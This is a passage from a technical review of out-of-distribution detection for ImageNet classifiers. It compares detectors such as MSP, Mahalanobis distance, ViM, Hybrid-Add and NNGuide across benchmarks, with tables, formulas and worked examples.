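| Classifier | Parameters | Pretraining before ImageNet-1K | Lowest FPR@95 | Highest AUROC |
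|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | None | 82.9% | 0.725 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | None | 80.2% | 0.742 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.9 million | None | 79.7% | 0.746 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.9 million | ImageNet-21K | 69.0% | 0.814 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 198 million | Without labels, then ImageNet-21K | 67.8% | 0.831 |
| EVA02-L | 305 million | Without labels, then ImageNet-21K | 65.0% | 0.842 |
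| DINOv2-g/14 | 1.1 billion | Without labels | 68.7% | 0.775 |
| DINOv3-7B | 6.7 billion | Without labels | 64.4% | 0.810 |

The lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%, so even the best combination of model and detector accepted almost two thirds of the new images. The model was a frozen DINOv3-7B backbone with a linear probe, a single layer trained to assign the ImageNet-1K labels. The detector was relative Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length 1.

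The 64.4% result also depends on choosing the detector after seeing the OOD results, and a developer who had to choose in advance could do much worse. On the same DINOv3 network, MSP accepted 80.2% of OOD images and plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 93.0%, little better than a detector that ignores the image.

Size helped within one family of smaller networks. The best result fell from 82.9% with EfficientNet-B0 to 74.5% with B7, which has about twelve times as many parameters. Among the strongest networks, size seems to matter much less than training. DINOv3-7B has 22 times as many parameters as EVA02-L but leads it by only 0.6 points, or four images.

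#### What pretraining adds

Seven pairs of classifiers allow a cleaner comparison, because the two in each pair have the same architecture and only one was pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Pretraining lowered FPR@95 in every pair, by 1.3 to 10.7 points, with an average of 4.7. The ViT-B/16 in the table improved the most, while a transformer of the same size trained with another recipe, DeiT3, improved by only 1.5 points.

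Training on labels for many classes also helped networks that had already learned from captions. Two ViT-B/16 networks pretrained with CLIP's method and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K each accepted 77.1% of out-of-distribution images. Adding a training stage on ImageNet-12K, a subset of ImageNet-21K, lowered this by 3.4 points on average, although ImageNet accuracy rose by at most 0.6 points.

### Is the test unusually hard?

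The selection process certainly makes the test set hard. Each image had to get past a person who was asked to confirm the wrong label, so the set favours pictures that resemble a known class. The 64.4% is a detector's failure rate on such pictures, and a detector should do better if most of the unfamiliar images it sees look unlike its known classes, such as airplanes among cats and dogs. But unlike the makers of some older test sets, the team did not choose images because a particular classifier had failed on them. The images also went through the same collection process as the ID data, which leaves detectors fewer differences in source or style to exploit.

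Models also miss out-of-distribution images that aren't close relatives of known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight image-text models that had no ImageNet training, scoring each image by the softmax probability of its best-matching class name, the equivalent of MSP. On average, the models accepted 83.1% of the close relatives and 75.6% of the other images as known classes.

Some of the training images are also mislabelled. Kisel and colleagues found South American wild cats and tigers among the training images for "tiger cat", a class that is supposed to contain striped domestic cats. A classifier trained on those pictures learns to label such wild cats "tiger cat", so accepting another one is consistent with its training. Balachandran's document test had a similar problem, because the supposedly new memos were already in the training data. Nobody has counted how many of the 655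 images have mislabelled counterparts in the training set, and Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the validation set. Retraining a classifier without the mislabelled images would show how much they matter. They can't explain everything, because the image-text models never trained on those labels and still accepted at least 71.8% with their best logit-based score.

Errors in the new labels are a smaller concern. If a tenth of the 655 images actually showed known classes, and the DINOv3 detector accepted 95% of those, it would still have accepted 61% of the rest. About 60% of the new labels would have to be wrong for that figure to fall to the 18.1% that DINOv3 reached on NINCO.

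The labels deserve an outside check. Animals make up 58% of the images, and Volkov and colleagues say their annotators were not wildlife experts. The second team found a known object in 197 of the 474 candidates previously marked as showing no known class. The two teams come from the same research group in Prague, and Rozumnyi and colleagues planned to release the dataset only after their paper was accepted.

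The small number of images adds little uncertainty. For a fixed detector, the standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.644\times0.356}{655}}\approx 0.019$$

This gives a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 68%. As a further check, the team repeatedly drew 655 random images from each of 14 other OOD sets. The average FPR@95 was within 0.13 points of the result on the full set.

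### Why do other tests look so much better?

With a smaller DINOv3 model, Barkley and colleagues reached AUROCs of 0.865 on SSB-hard and 0.908 on NINCO. The tests differ in their OOD images, metrics, ID classes and detectors, so these results don't necessarily conflict with an FPR@95 of 64.4%.

The choice of OOD images makes the largest measurable difference. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran the same networks and detectors on several OOD sets, with the same ID data. Each table cell gives the lowest FPR@95 and the highest AUROC, which may come from different detectors.

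| OOD set | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 59.4%, 0.865 | 16.9%, 0.967 | 18.1%, 0.960 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1%, 0.856 | 18.8%, 0.962 | 38.4%, 0.900 |
| SSB-hard | 73.1%, 0.783 | 33.1%, 0.927 | 51.4%, 0.855 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2%, 0.742 | 65.0%, 0.842 | 64.4%, 0.810 |

DINOv3-7B accepted 18.1% of NINCO images as in-distribution and 64.4% of Fi-ImageNet-1k images, a 46-point difference that comes only from changing the OOD images. The apparent gain from a stronger model also depends on the OOD set. Replacing ResNet-50 with EVA02-L lowered FPR@95 by 40 to 45 points on the three older sets but by only 15 on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Prior exposure may explain some of the difference, since EVA02-L was trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the classes in ImageNet-OOD and SSB-hard.

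EVA02-L's best FPR@95 averaged 22.6% over eleven older sets. The average was 12.2% over smaller samples from which Bitterwolf and colleagues had removed known objects, so correcting the older sets' labelling errors widens the gap between them and Fi-ImageNet-1k.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the metric. If in-distribution and OOD scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.865 would correspond to accepting about 53% of OOD images at the 95% threshold, and 0.908 to about 41%. Barkley and colleagues' result on SSB-hard is therefore close to the 51.4% in the table. The best detector on Fi-ImageNet-1k had an AUROC of 0.806, which would correspond to an FPR@95 of 66%, and its measured value was 64.4%.

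A similar AUROC doesn't always mean a similar FPR@95. IN1k-OOD, a set of 50,000 images, was the hardest of the older sets for EVA02-L. The network's highest AUROC was 0.833 on that set, close to its 0.842 on Fi-ImageNet-1k, but its lowest FPR@95 was 48.2% on IN1k-OOD and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

Barkley and colleagues also used only 200 known classes, compared with 1,000 here. With more known classes, a new object is more likely to have a close neighbour among them, but no experiment varies only the number of known classes, so the size of that effect is unknown. Barkley and colleagues' detectors also used no class labels, while most of Rozumnyi and colleagues' 21 did. A label-free detector might do much worse than 64.4% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, because plain Mahalanobis distance did so badly there.

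The comparison also shows that Li and colleagues' estimate of irreducible error applies only to the features of the network being tested, and that a smaller network with different training can do better. On ImageNet-OOD, an ordinary detector reached an AUROC of 0.962 with EVA02-L, while the oracle stayed below 0.95 with ViT-G/14, a network more than three times as large.

### Missing information and unused information

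Li and colleagues attribute detection errors to training a network only to separate the known classes. This can't fully explain the DINO models' errors, because their pretraining involved no classification. Labels are used later, to train the linear probe or to compute the class means for Mahalanobis distance.

DINO's objective doesn't guarantee the necessary features either, since it doesn't directly require a network to separate tayras from weasels. Even if the features do separate them, a detector fitted only to ID data may give that difference too little weight. Either problem could cause the DINO errors. Rozumnyi and colleagues did not train an oracle on DINOv3's features, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the 64.4% comes from each.

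Their tests of image-text models come closer to an answer. A method called NegLabel compares each picture with the names of *M* other things as well as the *C* known class names, and computes the share of the total similarity that goes to the known ones:

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(x,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(x,t_c)/\tau}+\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(x,\hat t_m)/\tau}}$$

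Here $t_c$ is the encoding of a known name, $\hat t_m$ is the encoding of an added name, sim is the cosine similarity, and τ is 0.01. A low share for the known names suggests that the picture is OOD. Suppose a photograph of a tayra has a similarity of 0.30 to the known name "weasel" and 0.34 to "tayra", and the other names contribute almost nothing. With "tayra" on the added list, the known names' share is 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%, and the detector flags the picture. Without "tayra", their share is nearly 100% and the detector accepts the picture, although the picture's encoding hasn't changed.

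The team first used names that GPT-5.4 suggested as easy to confuse with each known class. They then used the 522 correct names from the test set, which a real detector would not have. The table gives FPR@95 for four of the eight models.

| Model | Parameters | Best logit-based score | GPT-5.4's names | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 150 million | 87.0% | 73.4% | 33.6% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 428 million | 84.0% | 63.3% | 21.5% |
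| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 987 million | 72.5% | 53.6% | 8.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 1.9 billion | 71.8% | 51.3% | 6.0% |

With the correct names, SigLIP2-g accepted only 6.0% of the new images, so its encodings contain most of the information needed to recognise them. The detectors without those names failed to use that information. The 6.0% probably understates the model's error rate somewhat, because the team had kept only images whose subject they could name with confidence.

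From CLIP-B/16 to SigLIP2-g, the error with the correct names fell by more than four fifths, while the error of the best logit-based score fell by less than a fifth. The stronger models gained much more useful information than the ordinary scores could exploit. The models also differ in training data and methods, so the gains may not come from size alone.

Adding more names doesn't solve the selection problem. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the average FPR@95 over the eight models was 58.6% with GPT-5.4's names and 74.6% with names from WordNet, a large dictionary of concepts, chosen to be far from the known classes. On the iNaturalist plants, WordNet's names did better, with 1.2% against 40.4% for GPT-5.4's. Combining the two lists gave 58.8% on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 5.2% on the plants, slightly worse in each case than the better list alone. As with Li and colleagues' principal components, the best choice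 depends on which new things appear.

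## How do detectors combine logits and features?

The image-text models tested on Fi-ImageNet-1k had encoded most of the information needed to recognise the new objects, but the ordinary scores used it poorly. Hybrid detectors combine a network's logits and features to try to extract more of the information it has already computed.

### What each signal leaves out

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K has 2,048 features but only 1,000 logits, so the features can change along at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. If the columns of *W* are the class weights, we can split the features into two perpendicular parts:

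$$h=h_\parallel+h_\perp,\qquad W^\top h_\perp=0$$

Only $h_\parallel$ affects the logits. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers altered images until they looked like nothing in the training data, while changing only the part of the features that does not affect the logits. The network still labelled the images with high confidence. *CORE* (2026), which presents a newer hybrid, calls this a blind spot of all logit-based scores.

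Some networks lose less information between features and logits. ViT-B/16 has 768 features and 1,000 logits, so its logits may preserve all the information in the features. But MSP and energy still reduce those logits to a single number.

Distance scores have the opposite weakness, because they don't measure how strongly the features support a particular class. Wang and colleagues compared MSP with a simple feature score, the distance from the subspace that holds most of the ID features, on a BiT network trained on ImageNet-1K. The feature score did much better on Textures, with an AUROC of 0.977 against 0.798 for MSP, but worse on the iNaturalist plants, with 0.768 against 0.879. Mahalanobis distance, which uses the class means, reached 0.857 on the plants, still below MSP.

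Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate the difference between distance and logit-based scores with a classifier of cats and dogs. A fox may fall in the narrow gap between the two classes. Its features are close to familiar ones, so a distance score accepts it, but the classifier has low confidence in either label, so a logit-based score flags it. The classifier can also label an input far from both classes with very high confidence, and then only the distance score flags it. The example is idealised, since a real network may place foxes among the dogs, where neither score would flag them.

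### ViM, step by step

ViM (virtual-logit matching) adds an imaginary class for OOD inputs to the classifier's existing classes. It computes this class's logit from the features and uses the class's softmax probability as the detection score. The method needs no retraining or OOD data.

It begins by moving the origin of the feature space to absorb the biases *b*:

$$o=-(W^\top)^{+}b,\qquad h'=h-o$$

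The plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that exists even for non-square matrices. If the class weights are linearly independent, the logits are exactly $W^\top h'$. When there are more classes than features, the biases can usually be absorbed only approximately.

Wang and colleagues then stacked the shifted features of 200,000 training images as the rows of a matrix *X* and computed the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$. The *D* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace, where the ID features are mostly concentrated. The researchers set *D* to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for those with fewer. The remaining eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix *R*.

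For a new input, the residual is the length of the part of its features that lies outside the principal subspace:

$$r(x)=\lVert R^\top h'\rVert$$

Unlike Mahalanobis distance, the residual ignores the principal subspace completely and gives every direction outside it the same weight.

The residual can't serve as a logit yet, because softmax is very sensitive to scale. ViM multiplies it by a constant that makes its average over the training images equal to the average largest logit:

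$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_i \max_k z_k(x_i)}{\sum_i r(x_i)},\qquad z_0(x)=\alpha\, r(x)$$

The virtual logit $z_0$ then joins the real ones in the softmax:

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x)=\frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0}+\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

#### A worked example

If the largest logit averages 5 over the training images and the residual averages 1, α is 5. A typical ID image then has a virtual logit about as large as its largest real one, so its ViM score is just under 0.5. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images would be higher.

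| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (4, 1, 0) | (6, 1, 0) |
| Residual | 2 | 0.8 |
| Virtual logit | 10 | 4 |
| Sum of the exponentials of the real logits | 58.3 | 407.1 |
| Exponential of the virtual logit | 22,026 | 54.6 |
| ViM score | 0.997 | 0.12 |

ViM flags input A, although the classifier alone gives the predicted class a probability of 94%. Without the scaling constant, the virtual logit would be 2 and the score only 0.11, so the large residual would have almost no effect.

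Input B scores 0.12 and passes as ID. The score depends only on the logits and the residual, so an OOD input with the same values would also score 0.12 and pass.

#### What the softmax is doing

Applying an increasing function to a score doesn't change how it ranks inputs. Wang and colleagues use this to show that ViM ranks inputs in exactly the same order as a simple sum:

$$\alpha\, r(x)-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

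The second term is the energy score, so ViM is energy plus a scaled residual. For the two inputs above, the sums are about 5.9 and −2.0.

When a detector adds the two signals, one can cancel the other, so ViM can miss inputs that one of its components would catch. If input A had logits of (12, 1, 0) and the same residual of 2, its ViM score would fall from 0.997 to 0.12. The residual alone would flag this image, but ViM would accept it because the classifier is so confident.

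ViM also helps less when the residual is small. On the BiT network, the residual averaged 8.16 for Textures but 4.65 for iNaturalist, the lowest of the four OOD sets. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains ViM's moderate result on iNaturalist's plant images. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar case for networks that label every pixel of an image. Some simple anomalies lay within the dominant ID directions, so projecting onto a subspace could not separate them cleanly.

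The constant α sets how much each signal counts. Wang and colleagues multiplied it by various factors and found the original value best overall. They found it easy to tune α for particular OOD sets but hard to improve detection on all of them at once. The right balance may also depend on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the geometry of a network's features is related to which detectors do well on it.

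### Hybrid-Add

Li and colleagues built a simpler hybrid, Hybrid-Add, to test whether logits and features fail on different inputs. It normalises the Mahalanobis and MSP scores and adds them.

Without normalisation, the distance would drown out the confidence. In the earlier example with 500 features, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 32 on ID inputs, while MSP can never vary by more than 1. A common remedy is to subtract each score's ID mean *m* and divide by its ID standard deviation *s*, which gives

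$$S_{\text{add}}(x)=\frac{S_{\text{Maha}}(x)-m_1}{s_1}+\frac{S_{\text{MSP}}(x)-m_2}{s_2}$$

Suppose confidence on ID images averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.15. An OOD image with a confidence of 1 gets −0.67 from the MSP term, the lowest possible value. If its distance is 3 standard deviations above average, the total is still 2.33. High confidence can cancel a large distance in ViM, which uses logits with no upper limit, but it can't here because the MSP term uses a probability, which can't exceed 1.

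Low confidence has a much larger effect. For a photograph of a crowded desk with a confidence of 0.30, the MSP term adds 4 to the score, so Hybrid-Add may reject the image even if its features are closer to the ID data than average. Like MSP, Hybrid-Add can mistake uncertainty about the label for a new class. Li and colleagues found that it helped on benchmarks only for some models and datasets.

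### Weighting confidence by similarity

Park and colleagues multiply the two signals instead of adding them. Their method, NNGuide, starts from a confidence *c(x)*, by default the negative of the energy score. It keeps the features and confidences of a random 1% of the training images in a bank, which for ImageNet-1K is about 13,000 images. For a new input, it multiplies the confidence of each bank image by the cosine similarity between that image's features and the input's, and averages the *n* largest products (10 by default):

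$$G(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{(i)}\cos(h_{(i)},h),\qquad S_{\text{NNG}}(x)=-\,c(x)\,G(x)$$

With the minus sign, a higher score means an image is more OOD. Weighting the bank images by confidence favours clear examples of the known classes and reduces the influence of odd training images.

Suppose the ten selected bank images all have a confidence of 10. The values below are made up to show the mechanism.

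| Input | Confidence | Average cosine | Guidance *G* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 90 |
| Airplane with a confident label | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
| Fox between cat and dog | 4 | 0.7 | 7 | 28 |

Energy alone doesn't separate the airplane from the cat, and similarity alone puts the fox much closer to the cat than to the airplane. Multiplying the two scores puts both the fox and the airplane well below the cat. The product also needs no scaling constant, because multiplying either factor by a positive number doesn't change the ranking. But extreme confidence can make up for low similarity. An airplane with a confidence of 30 would score 90, the same as the cat.

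Park and colleagues prove that the product is zero or negative for inputs far enough from the bank. Their condition requires a distance of 2 between vectors of length 1, which only exactly opposite vectors reach. A cosine of zero or less to every bank image would be enough, but even that is rare in a ResNet-50 because its final features are never negative. In practice, the guidance therefore lowers the confidence of distant inputs but doesn't guarantee that they fall below the threshold.

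*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes among its comparisons a hybrid that multiplies the signals in another way. This hybrid weights the Mahalanobis distance to each likely class by a power of that class's probability, then subtracts a multiple of the distance to the overall mean, as in the relative Mahalanobis distance.

### Combining detectors through p-values

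ViM and Hybrid-Add both have to put different quantities on one scale. As Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues explain in *Combine and Conquer* (2024), matching means and standard deviations doesn't correct for skewed distributions or ones with several peaks. A p-value avoids the problem by replacing each score with its rank among held-back ID inputs, called the calibration set. With *N* such inputs, the p-value for detector *i* is

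$$u_i(x)=\frac{1+\#\{\text{calibration inputs with a score of at least } S_i(x)\}}{1+N}$$

If 9 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as a new image, the new image's p-value is 0.01. That p-value means the same thing whether the score is a distance, an energy or anything else.

#### Flagging an input on one strong signal

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use p-values to avoid the cancellation that affects sums. With *M* detectors, they sort the p-values from smallest to largest and flag the input if, for any position *i* in that order,

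$$u_{(i)}\le\frac{i\,\eta}{M\,(1+\epsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{M}1/j}$$

Here η is the share of ID inputs the operator is willing to reject, and ε is a safety margin that accounts for the calibration set's limited size. With two detectors, η = 10% and ε = 1, the rule flags an input if either p-value is at most 1.7% or both are at most 3.3%.

Suppose a distance score and a logit-based score are independent and both follow N(0,1) on ID inputs. On OOD inputs the distance rises by 3, but the classifier is unusually confident, so the logit-based score falls by 3. The sum of the scores then has the same distribution for ID and OOD inputs. A detector that uses the sum and rejects 10% of ID inputs therefore catches only 10% of OOD inputs, while the p-value rule catches about 81%.

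The sum has the advantage when both scores rise slightly on OOD inputs. If each score rises by 1, the sum catches 55% of OOD inputs and the p-value rule catches 25%. Part of this gap arises because the p-value rule would reject only about 3% of ID inputs in this example, although it is allowed to reject 10%.

That caution guarantees, with a probability chosen in advance, that the detector rejects no more than a share η of ID inputs, however strongly the scores depend on each other, as long as the calibration set is large enough. The guarantee doesn't cover the share of OOD inputs the detector catches, which depends on what those inputs are. Adding more scores also makes it harder for one score to flag an input alone. Magesh and colleagues combined 11 scores on a ResNet-34, and with the same η and ε, a single score would need a p-value of about 0.15% to do so.

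#### Adding up weak signals

Dadalto and colleagues combined 14 detectors, including MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance and ViM itself, with a formula that the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed in 1925:

$$F(x)=-2\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ln u_i(x)$$

One small p-value can make the sum large, and so can several moderately small ones. With two detectors, p-values of 0.01 and 0.80 give a sum of 9.7, and two of 0.09 give 9.6. Fisher's method would flag both cases at a threshold of 7.8, which would reject 10% of ID inputs if the detectors were independent. The rule of Magesh and colleagues, with the settings above, would flag only the first case.

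Detectors that score the same image are not independent, so the usual threshold for Fisher's sum is wrong. Dadalto and colleagues correct the threshold, but this doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC, and every detector still has equal weight in the sum. Several of the 14 detectors use little except the logits, so if they all score a confidently labelled image wrongly, the same error enters the sum several times.

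On a ResNet-50, Fisher's method did slightly better than a plain average of the normalised scores, with a mean AUROC of 0.898 over eight OOD sets compared with 0.893.

### The limit on any combination

As with the overlapping cats and dogs, no score computed from a network's features beats chance if ID and OOD inputs have the same distribution of features. Hybrids that use only the last layer's features and the logits face this limit too, because any such score *g* is a function of the features alone:

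$$S(x)=g\big(h,\;W^\top h+b\big)=\tilde g(h)$$

Everything else in the formula, such as ViM's subspace, NNGuide's bank or a calibration set, is fixed before the new input arrives.

The argument also applies when ID and OOD inputs only partly overlap in feature space. Let *d* be the largest difference between the shares of ID and OOD inputs in any one region of that space. A detector accepts the inputs in some region, so if it accepts 95% of ID inputs, it must accept at least 95% − *d* of OOD inputs. If *d* is 30%, no combination of logits and features can bring the FPR@95 below 65%.

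A hybrid can still outperform both of its components below this limit. Unlike a logit-based score, it can use variation that the classification layer discards. It can also give more weight than Mahalanobis distance does to the directions that the classifier uses.

#### Reading earlier layers

The limit changes if a detector also reads earlier layers, where two images with identical final features can still differ.

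Magesh and colleagues tested the benefit of combining layers on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, allowing 10% false alarms. Mahalanobis distance on the last layer of features detected 85.5% of images from an ImageNet test set and 82.8% of house numbers. Combining the distances from five layers through p-values raised these rates to 96.9% and 87.9%. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (2024) also reports that this approach beats using the last layer alone. But these OOD images come from different collections than the ID images, so some of the gain may be due to differences in image quality or style.

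More layers can also make detection worse. When Wang and colleagues added features from lower layers to the Mahalanobis distance score on their BiT network, the average AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.56. These features may contain useful information, but a score that weights them badly adds more noise than signal.

The best layer also depends on the OOD data. In the ResNet-34 tests, Mahalanobis distances from the second, third and fifth layers helped detect ImageNet images but helped little with house numbers, for which the fourth layer was more useful. Choosing layers is therefore hard for a developer who doesn't know what new inputs to expect, just as choosing directions within one layer is.

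## Do combined detectors work more reliably?

Developers rarely know what new inputs a system will receive, so a hybrid detector would be most useful if it did reasonably well on every kind of OOD data, even if it wasn't the best on any of them. Early tests suggested that ViM, which adds a scaled feature residual to the energy score, could do this.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on a BiT network trained only on ImageNet-1K, using Textures, the iNaturalist plants, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O as OOD sets. OpenImage-O contains 17,632 varied photographs that people checked one by one. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images chosen because a classifier confidently assigned them to known classes, which puts logit-based scores at a disadvantage. The table gives AUROCs. KL Matching compares an image's class probabilities with the average probabilities for each known class.

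| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.842 | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.571 | 0.773 |
| Energy | 0.848 | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.636 | 0.785 |
| KL Matching | 0.890 | 0.869 | 0.930 | 0.657 | 0.836 |
| Residual | 0.806 | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.816 | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.831 | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.804 | 0.866 |
| ViM | 0.915 | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.839 | 0.909 |

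ViM beat both of its components, energy and the residual, on all four sets. At the 95% threshold it accepted 41% of OOD images on average, compared with 53% for Mahalanobis distance. Its one weak result was on iNaturalist, where KL Matching did better using only the classifier's probabilities.

These results are good evidence that ViM is consistent. It averaged 0.909, while the other five scores would have averaged 0.903 even if someone had known in advance which of them to use on each set.

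The advantage nearly disappeared on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, where ViM averaged 0.962 and Mahalanobis distance 0.960. That small lead came from Textures, since on the other three sets Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.966 and ViM 0.965.

Wang and colleagues also tried four more networks, and ViM had the highest average AUROC on each. But on one of them, a vision transformer called DeiT, ViM accepted 70.0% of OOD images at the 95% threshold, compared with 66.4% for MSP.

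Li and colleagues confirmed the gain on Textures with other networks. They found that both ViM and Hybrid-Add, their own sum of normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores, noticeably improved detection on this dataset for many models. They take this as evidence that logits and features can fail on different inputs.

### Less help with ordinary new classes

On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues found that neither hybrid consistently beat MSP or Mahalanobis distance. ViM improved on Mahalanobis distance for ResNets on ImageNet-OOD, but for the two vision transformers it made almost no difference or lowered the AUROC. Mahalanobis distance computed on components chosen with OOD data beat ViM on all the networks, so ViM did not use all the useful information in the features.

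One possible reason is that ViM's residual ignores the directions in which ID features vary most. In the CIFAR test by Ren and colleagues, those were the directions in which the new classes stood out. Textures look unlike photographs of objects, so their features are more likely to lie outside the usual subspace.

Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing nine detectors, including ViM, on 13 network architectures. On ImageNet-OOD, the newer detectors improved very little on MSP. ViM was also one of the two detectors whose output changed a lot when the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich.

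To test this sensitivity more broadly, they compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes. They divided each set into 100 groups by visual distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, which they measured with a separate network trained on a different photo collection. At similar distances, the newer detectors flagged the renditions of known classes more readily than the new classes. A hybrid can therefore score higher on a benchmark by detecting style, even when the operator wants it to accept familiar objects in any style.

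Yang and colleagues also attribute the newer detectors' gains on earlier benchmarks to accepting more misclassified ID images, which MSP tends to flag. This raises overall AUROC even if the newer detector is no better at separating correctly classified images from new classes. It is a real improvement for new-class detection, because the misclassified images are ID, but an operator who wants to catch wrong labels will miss more of them.

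### Twenty-six classifiers on NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues used NINCO to test eleven detectors on 26 classifiers. They computed FPR@95 for each of the 64 new classes and averaged the results. The table averages their figures over the classifiers and shows how much each score differed from MSP in the best and worst cases.

| Score | Average FPR@95 | Classifiers where it beat MSP | Largest improvement on MSP | Largest deterioration |
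|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.9% | | | |
| Mahalanobis | 61.2% | 15 of 26 | 26.1 points | 24.2 points |
| ViM | 59.2% | 17 of 26 | 27.1 points | 26.0 points |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 54.7% | 22 of 26 | 22.7 points | 5.5 points |

ViM was slightly better than MSP on average but much less predictable. On a BiT network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, replacing MSP with ViM lowered FPR@95 from 67.8% to 40.7%. On an EfficientNet trained partly on another network's labels for a huge image collection, it raised FPR@95 from 63.2% to 89.2%. ViM was the best of the eleven detectors on only two classifiers.

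ViM does better against MSP when measured by AUROC, beating it on 22 of the 26 classifiers, but relative Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on all 26. Relative Mahalanobis distance also had a lower FPR@95 than ViM on 21 of them, although it uses only features and class labels.

ViM's usefulness also depended on pretraining. On a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM cut FPR@95 by 19.3 points compared with MSP, including improvements on the harder classes. Without that pretraining, the cut was 0.1 points. Combining feature and logit scores helped only where the features already contained information that MSP didn't capture.

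On the older test sets, ViM was the best detector for the pretrained ViT. On NINCO it came third, with an FPR@95 of 32.6%, behind Mahalanobis distance at 27.5% and relative Mahalanobis distance at 31.2%. Removing known objects may have changed the order, but NINCO also contains different out-of-distribution classes, so this comparison can't separate the two causes.

#### A blank image can pass

Bitterwolf and colleagues also ran 17 simple synthetic tests, using images such as plain black or white ones, which a camera might produce if it failed or something covered the lens. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images. ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers.

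On the pretrained ViT, MSP and Mahalanobis distance rejected every white image, but ViM accepted them all. ViM adds a scaled residual and an energy term into one score, which may explain how this can happen.

Suppose there are 1,000 classes and the largest logit averages 15 on ID images. The scaling constant makes the scaled residual average 15 too. The energy is about −15, so the two sum to a score of about 0 for a typical ID image. If a blank image produces features close to zero after ViM's shift of origin, its residual and logits are also close to zero, so its energy is about −log 1,000, or −6.9.

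Energy alone would flag the blank image, because −6.9 is well above −15. ViM gives it a total of −6.9, which is below the typical ID score of 0, so the image looks more familiar than an ordinary one. Adding the residual therefore makes the detector accept an image it should reject. Nobody has checked whether this happened on the ViT, but the calculation shows that a hybrid can fail on an input that one of its components detects.

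### Better scaling without the logits

The fix in *Mahalanobis++*, scaling every feature vector to length 1, needs no logits. Plain Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance matrix Σ. Under that assumption, the lengths in a class with mean μ should stay close to

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, for example, the length would be about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Müller and Hein found that the feature vectors of a SwinV2-B transformer, which has 1,024 features, varied far more in length, both within and between classes. Images with longer feature vectors got higher OOD scores, whether or not they were OOD. Artificially lengthening the feature vectors of OOD images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse.

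Normalising the vectors removes this effect and makes the shared covariance a better fit. On SwinV2-B, the gap between individual class variances and the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12 after normalisation. On a ViT where Mahalanobis distance already worked well, the gap was 0.05 before and after.

Across 44 ImageNet models, *Mahalanobis++* reports consistent improvements over ordinary Mahalanobis distance and better results than other recent detectors. Its normalised score accepted 18.4% of NINCO on a ConvNeXt V2-L, while ViM accepted 32.6% on the best of all 26 classifiers it was tested on. The networks differ, so the gap doesn't measure the advantage of normalisation over a hybrid score like ViM.

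Other evidence also suggests that using the features better can bring much of the improvement expected from a hybrid. On SwinV2-B, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an FPR@95 of 62.8% for Mahalanobis distance and 54.8% for ViM, so the hybrid helped, but MSP alone did better still, at 51.1%. A score based on the cosine between an image's features and the class means, which ignores the features' length, averaged 55.9% over the 26 classifiers, compared with 59.2% for ViM. It failed several of the synthetic tests on only seven of those classifiers.

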